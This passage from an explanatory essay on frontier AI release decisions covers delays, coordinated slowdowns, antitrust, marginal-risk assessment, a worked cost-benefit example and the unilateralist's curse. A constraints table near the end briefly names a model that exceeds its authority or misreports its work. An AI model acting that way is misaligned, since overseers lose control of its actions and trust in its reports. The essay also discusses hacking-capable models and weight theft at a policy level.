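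A delay also needs a condition for ending it that an outside evaluator can check, such as "an outside team has failed to copy a dummy set of weights in four weeks of trying". Anthropic will extend the pause if it is dissatisfied in January, but an evaluator can't check whether Anthropic is satisfied.

### Does holding back help less careful rivals?

CBS News reports that opponents of a slowdown think the risks are overstated and that restrictions could let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said companies should manage the risks themselves. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives". Huang sells the chips AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown would hurt his business, though that doesn't make the case against a slowdown wrong.

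How much of its lead a developer loses by delaying a model depends on the rival. Amodei treats six to 12 months as the usual upper limit of the American lead over China, and a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, it would lose nearly half its lead by delaying six weeks.

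A delay is less worrying if it benefits a domestic competitor that takes similar precautions. OpenAI had just shelved a model, so losing some ground to it would mainly hurt Anthropic's investors. The argument against delay is stronger when a developer with weak safeguards is only weeks behind. In that case, a long delay by one company might well do more harm than good.

The objection that a slowdown would shrink the lead over China is weaker against a delay used to improve security than against one with no particular purpose. Anthropic's delay was partly meant to protect the next model's weights. Training that model sooner on poorly secured computers could let a Chinese spy agency steal the weights, which would erode the lead that opponents of a slowdown want to keep.

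thezvi thinks that the United States has enough of an advantage to afford reasonable precautions, and asks Amodei a question that the essay leaves open: would he want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined? If he would, rivals are the main obstacle and the task is to reach an agreement. If he would not, competition is only one of his reasons for continuing.

### Holding back together

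An agreement would answer much of the objection about rivals. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support after Amodei's September essay. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Putting the agreement into practice would be harder, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

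On 30 November OpenAI asked every frontier developer to commit to giving up superintelligence rather than losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that the statement had no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Companies can't all stop at the same point unless they measure their progress in the same way.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one on 22 November. InfoQ reports that he proposed perplexity as the basis for an industry-wide standard of AI capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

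perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies could agree, for instance, not to train any model below a certain perplexity until they had reached a set level of security.

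The measure is attractive for this purpose because it gives a single number, a developer can track it throughout pretraining, and it saturates more slowly than an exam with a fixed set of questions. An outside body would have to keep the test passages secret, because a model that had seen them in training would predict them too well. It would also have to adjust the scores for differences in how companies divide text into tokens.

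Perplexity is much less suited to decisions about release. GPT-6.1 Astra and the later GPT-6 models share a base model, so its perplexity can't distinguish a version that OpenAI shelved from one that it sold. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model can break into a network, or how much more it can do with good tools. A shared perplexity threshold could help companies decide when to postpone training, but they would still need to test separately for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before release.

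Competition law is another obstacle. American antitrust law lets a company delay a product on its own but restricts agreements between competitors to do so, because such agreements could leave customers paying for worse products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

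The subscribers would need to show that the companies agreed to withhold products, not just that they publicly supported the same idea, and the companies kept releasing models that autumn. But the suit may discourage the conversations that a joint delay would require. Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

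They can both be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Companies can share test methods or warnings about dangerous incidents and still compete freely, but agreeing on launch dates restricts competition. A broad waiver could let the two leading developers protect their position in the name of safety, so a waiver should cover test methods, incident reports and capability thresholds, but exclude prices, customers and release dates. If a joint delay is necessary, a government should order it openly rather than leave the companies to agree on it privately.

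## Choosing a constraint and recording the decision

Unless a government orders a joint delay, each developer has to decide alone what to do with a dangerous model. By this stage the review has produced test results, a security assessment and a ranking of the people the model could harm. The developer still has to compare each option with what would happen otherwise, because a very capable model may add little danger if criminals already have something similar.

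### What to compare

The comparison begins with marginal risk, the risk that a release would add. For published weights, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) measures this against closed models and older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* summarises the method in six steps. The assessor specifies the threat, establishes how large the risk already is, and examines existing defences. The assessor then gives evidence of the added risk, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

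The result of an assessment depends on which models are compared. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests before release, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well.

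Small marginal risks add up. If each release raises the risk by 5 per cent, 15 releases will double it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends that companies or regulators first set the total risk they will tolerate. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights.

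The developer also has to estimate four things that change with time: its lead over rivals, the repairs defenders could make during a delay, the benefits users would lose, and the chance of a leak. A count of software flaws is a poor measure of potential harm because attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of known flaws, according to Just Security, although models that build attacks on their own could raise that share. Restricted access also preserves some benefits besides repairs. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

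### Whether release helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of AI research would help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they could get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the work but not to produce it themselves.

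The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many extra people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Software does well on all three, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace all the locks in the system. Some viruses have no vaccine. Criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can remove.

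Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers had too readily borrowed arguments for openness from computer security. They were writing about models such as GPT-2, whose likely misuse was deception. The arguments apply much better to a model that finds software flaws, because defenders can use its results to write patches. They apply poorly to a model that helps with biological weapons, because a few months' notice is of little use against a new virus unless somebody can develop a vaccine or improve screening in that time.

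Even with software, defenders may gain little if attackers get the same model on the same day. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) treat this as a race in *The Oracle's Gambit*. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. The developer chooses how long the defender has the new model before the attacker gets it.

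In the simulation, when attackers and defenders received each new model at the same time, from GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and defenders ended up hardly better off. When only defenders had Mythos Preview, the frequency fell to 0.26. Withholding a model from everyone gave defenders no such advantage, because both sides kept the older one.

For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks if the two sides were competing over two flaws and 12 weeks if there was only one. The actual restricted stage lasted nine weeks. The number of weeks is the least reliable part of the result, because the researchers got their success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, chose the size of the losses from delay themselves, and left out competition between developers. Some head start was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of runs with varied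 success rates, so that finding is firmer. Landolt and colleagues add that a developer counting its own lost income may choose a shorter delay than would be best for society.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has a model that finds software flaws. The developer measures benefit and harm in the same arbitrary units. General release would bring a benefit of 8 a month and restricted access for defenders would bring 2, so each month of delay would lose 6 units of benefit. Harm from general release would be 10 in the first month, then 9, 8 and 7 as maintainers fix flaws. Two assumptions keep the example simple: maintainers work at the same pace under both options, and restricted access does no harm unless the model leaks.

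| Month of delay | Harm avoided | Benefit given up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 34 | 24 | 10 |

A four-month delay is worth 10. Each extra month adds less than the one before, and if harm kept falling at the same rate, a fifth month would add nothing. The developer therefore has a reason to delay release and a reason to limit the delay.

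If there is a 30 per cent chance that the model leaks immediately and causes the full harm despite the restriction, the expected harm avoided falls to 70 per cent of 34, or 23.8. The delay still costs 24, so the gain disappears. It would also disappear if the true harm were 30 per cent lower than the developer estimated. Reducing the chance of a leak to 10 per cent would restore a gain of 6.6, which helps estimate the value of better security. These figures suit a theft of weights better than an incident like the one at Anthropic's supplier, which did little known harm.

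A rival can also change the answer. Suppose another company releases an equivalent model after two months. If the developer still waits four months, it avoids only the first two months' harm, which is 19, and gives up 24, for a net loss of 5. If it opens access when its rival does, it avoids the same harm but gives up only 12, for a net gain of 7.

The loss of 5 also assumes that users get nothing from the rival's model. If they can switch to it, they lose less, and much of the loss from waiting falls on the developer as lost income. A developer should count the two losses separately, because lost sales are a weaker reason than lost public benefits to expose other people to harm.

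Complete non-release is worse than restricted access unless it prevents a leak. It gives up all 8 units a month, or 32 over four months, to gain only 2. Nobody outside the company could use the model to fix flaws during that time, so the harm could still start near 10 when the model is eventually released.

### Catastrophes, victims and rights

A small chance of catastrophe can outweigh the rest of the calculation. Suppose general release also carries a one-in-1,000 chance each month of a disaster with a harm of 10,000. That adds 10 to the expected harm every month, so the gain from a four-month delay rises from 10 to 50. If the chance is one in 10,000, the gain is only 14. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The developer should therefore set a separate limit for catastrophic risk in advance, and choose a stricter constraint if it can't show that the model's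 risk is below that limit.

The totals also don't show who benefits and who is harmed. In the example, the developer's customers receive most of the benefit, while much of the harm may fall on patients whose hospital never bought the model. Listing gains and losses separately for each group shows this, but somebody still has to judge whether the distribution is fair.

Some rights should be left out of the calculation, because when harms and benefits are added together, enough satisfied customers can always outweigh one dissident's imprisonment. A developer should first discard any option that the rights review found would cause severe and irreparable harm of this kind, and use the calculation only to choose among the rest.

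### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers may face the same decision at about the same time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this makes a bad release more likely even if all of them mean well. If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

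Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41 per cent. With ten developers, it would be about 65 per cent.

Real developers' errors aren't fully independent. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to be right or wrong together. The chance of at least one bad release would then fall towards 10 per cent, but when they were wrong, none would be left to object.

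Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing evidence, deferring to a vote or an existing institution, or holding oneself to a higher standard. In the example, if all five followed a majority vote, the chance of a wrong release would fall below 1 per cent. Developers have no such vote and know little about one another's reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of having to suspend training without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. A government institute that tests models from several companies could at least warn a developer that its judgement was unusually optimistic.

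A joint delay has the same problem, because one company can spoil it by refusing. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of rejecting a worthwhile delay, it would fail 41 per cent of the time.

Critics usually reply that acting alone has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, among others, and argues that people who want to stop something should point to specific harms instead of a general rule. Bostrom and colleagues accept much of the history but answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past.

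In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that a researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the harm. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and places future AI in all three categories. By that reasoning, the curse is a strong argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since no later stage can undo the mistake, and a weaker one against a hosted release that the developer can withdraw.

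The essay's reply is also less persuasive when applied to AI companies than to lone dissenters. Semmelweis had little to gain from defying his colleagues, whereas a developer earns money by releasing its model. The curse occurs even among people who care only about the common good, and commercial pressure makes it worse.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ignore the claim that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The worked example seems to contradict them, because a rival's release changed the best choice. A reasonable compromise is to count a rival's model only once it is available. Otherwise, five developers could cause harm by all releasing their models because each expected the others to do so.

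### The written record

A developer should write down its decision before anyone knows how it will turn out. The record for the hypothetical model could look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Two outside assessors agree that the model finds serious flaws without help. Nobody has tested it against a network with active defenders. |
| Decision and decision-maker | The chief executive chose four months of restricted access for 50 organisations that maintain software. |
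| Dissent | The head of security put the chance of a leak at 30 per cent, not 10, and wanted to keep the model in-house. |
| Options rejected | General release: expected harm exceeds the added benefit in each of the four months. No release: defenders would lose a tool for repairs. Open weights: nobody could reverse the decision. |
| Conditions for widening access | Half the serious flaws have patches and outside testers can't defeat the classifiers, or a rival releases an equivalent model. |
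| Conditions for withdrawing access | Someone outside the approved list reaches the model, or staff miss a planted case of misuse. |
| Review date | Day 60, or within a week of a rival's release |
| Public summary | Everything above except details of unrepaired flaws and anything that would help an intruder |

The head of security prefers to keep the model in-house because of an estimated 30 per cent chance of a leak. At that probability, restricted access loses 0.2, while keeping the model in-house gains 2 if that prevents any leak. The company knows to investigate that estimate because the entry on dissent records it, rather than noting only that "concerns were discussed".

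The evidence should include what nobody managed to test. According to thezvi, Apollo Research's reports on OpenAI are meant to do this. The reasons for rejecting other options are equally useful, because a company can nearly always find a reason for the option it prefers.

A record needs conditions that trigger a review, as well as a review date. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It also updates a report if it has reason to believe the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. But it skips the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. In the worked example, the best decision changed after two months although the model stayed the same. The conditions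 therefore need to cover rivals and repairs as well as the model.

Publishing a summary lets outsiders compare the decision with later events. It also gives other developers evidence for their own decisions, which is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

### Matching findings to constraints

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Z.AI took the middle option with GLM-5.3, giving it first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through hosted access, and only later making it available for download. The framework sensibly treats an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold sooner than a hosted one, because users can remove the open-weight model's safeguards. But it leaves the boundaries between zones to overall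 judgement, so a developer eager to publish could justify placing its model in a less restrictive zone.

The choice of constraint depends on more than whether a model has a dangerous capability. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking, and it responded by requiring stronger safeguards for release. The table therefore combines capabilities with the other findings. If a model fits several rows, the developer should apply the constraints from all of them.

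| Finding | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Attackers gain little beyond what they can already download, and total risk is within the limit | Open weights or general hosted access |
| Strong hacking ability, with weak or untested safeguards | Restricted access for people who can repair software, with a date for the next decision |
| Strong hacking ability, with safeguards that withstand outside attack | General access with classifiers, and trusted access for vetted defenders |
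| Serious help with biological weapons | Hosted access with strict classifiers, or no release if they fail; fewer safeguards only for vetted institutions |
| Security too weak to stop the likely thief | No wider access, and fewer copies of the weights, until an outside assessor finds the protection adequate |
| The model exceeds its authority or misreports its work | No release, and only contained internal use while staff correct and retest it |
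| One type of customer could cause severe, irreparable harm to people's rights | No access for that type of customer, whatever it would pay |

A company can fill in every part of the record and still have made up its mind beforehand. Several signs should make a reader suspicious:

- The company fixed the launch date before testing began and never considered moving it.
- It decided what a threshold meant only after seeing the results.
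- The record discusses one option, or rejects the others in a sentence that could apply to any model.
- No outsider had a chance to look for dangers the company hadn't thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's framework a score of zero on this point.
- The company hasn't published its account of how the harm could happen, even with the dangerous details removed.
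- The review date passed and nobody reviewed anything.

A careful review may still end in the release the company wanted, so the outcome alone proves little about the review. Asking the decision-maker which test result would have changed the decision reveals more. If they can't name one, the tests probably had no influence.
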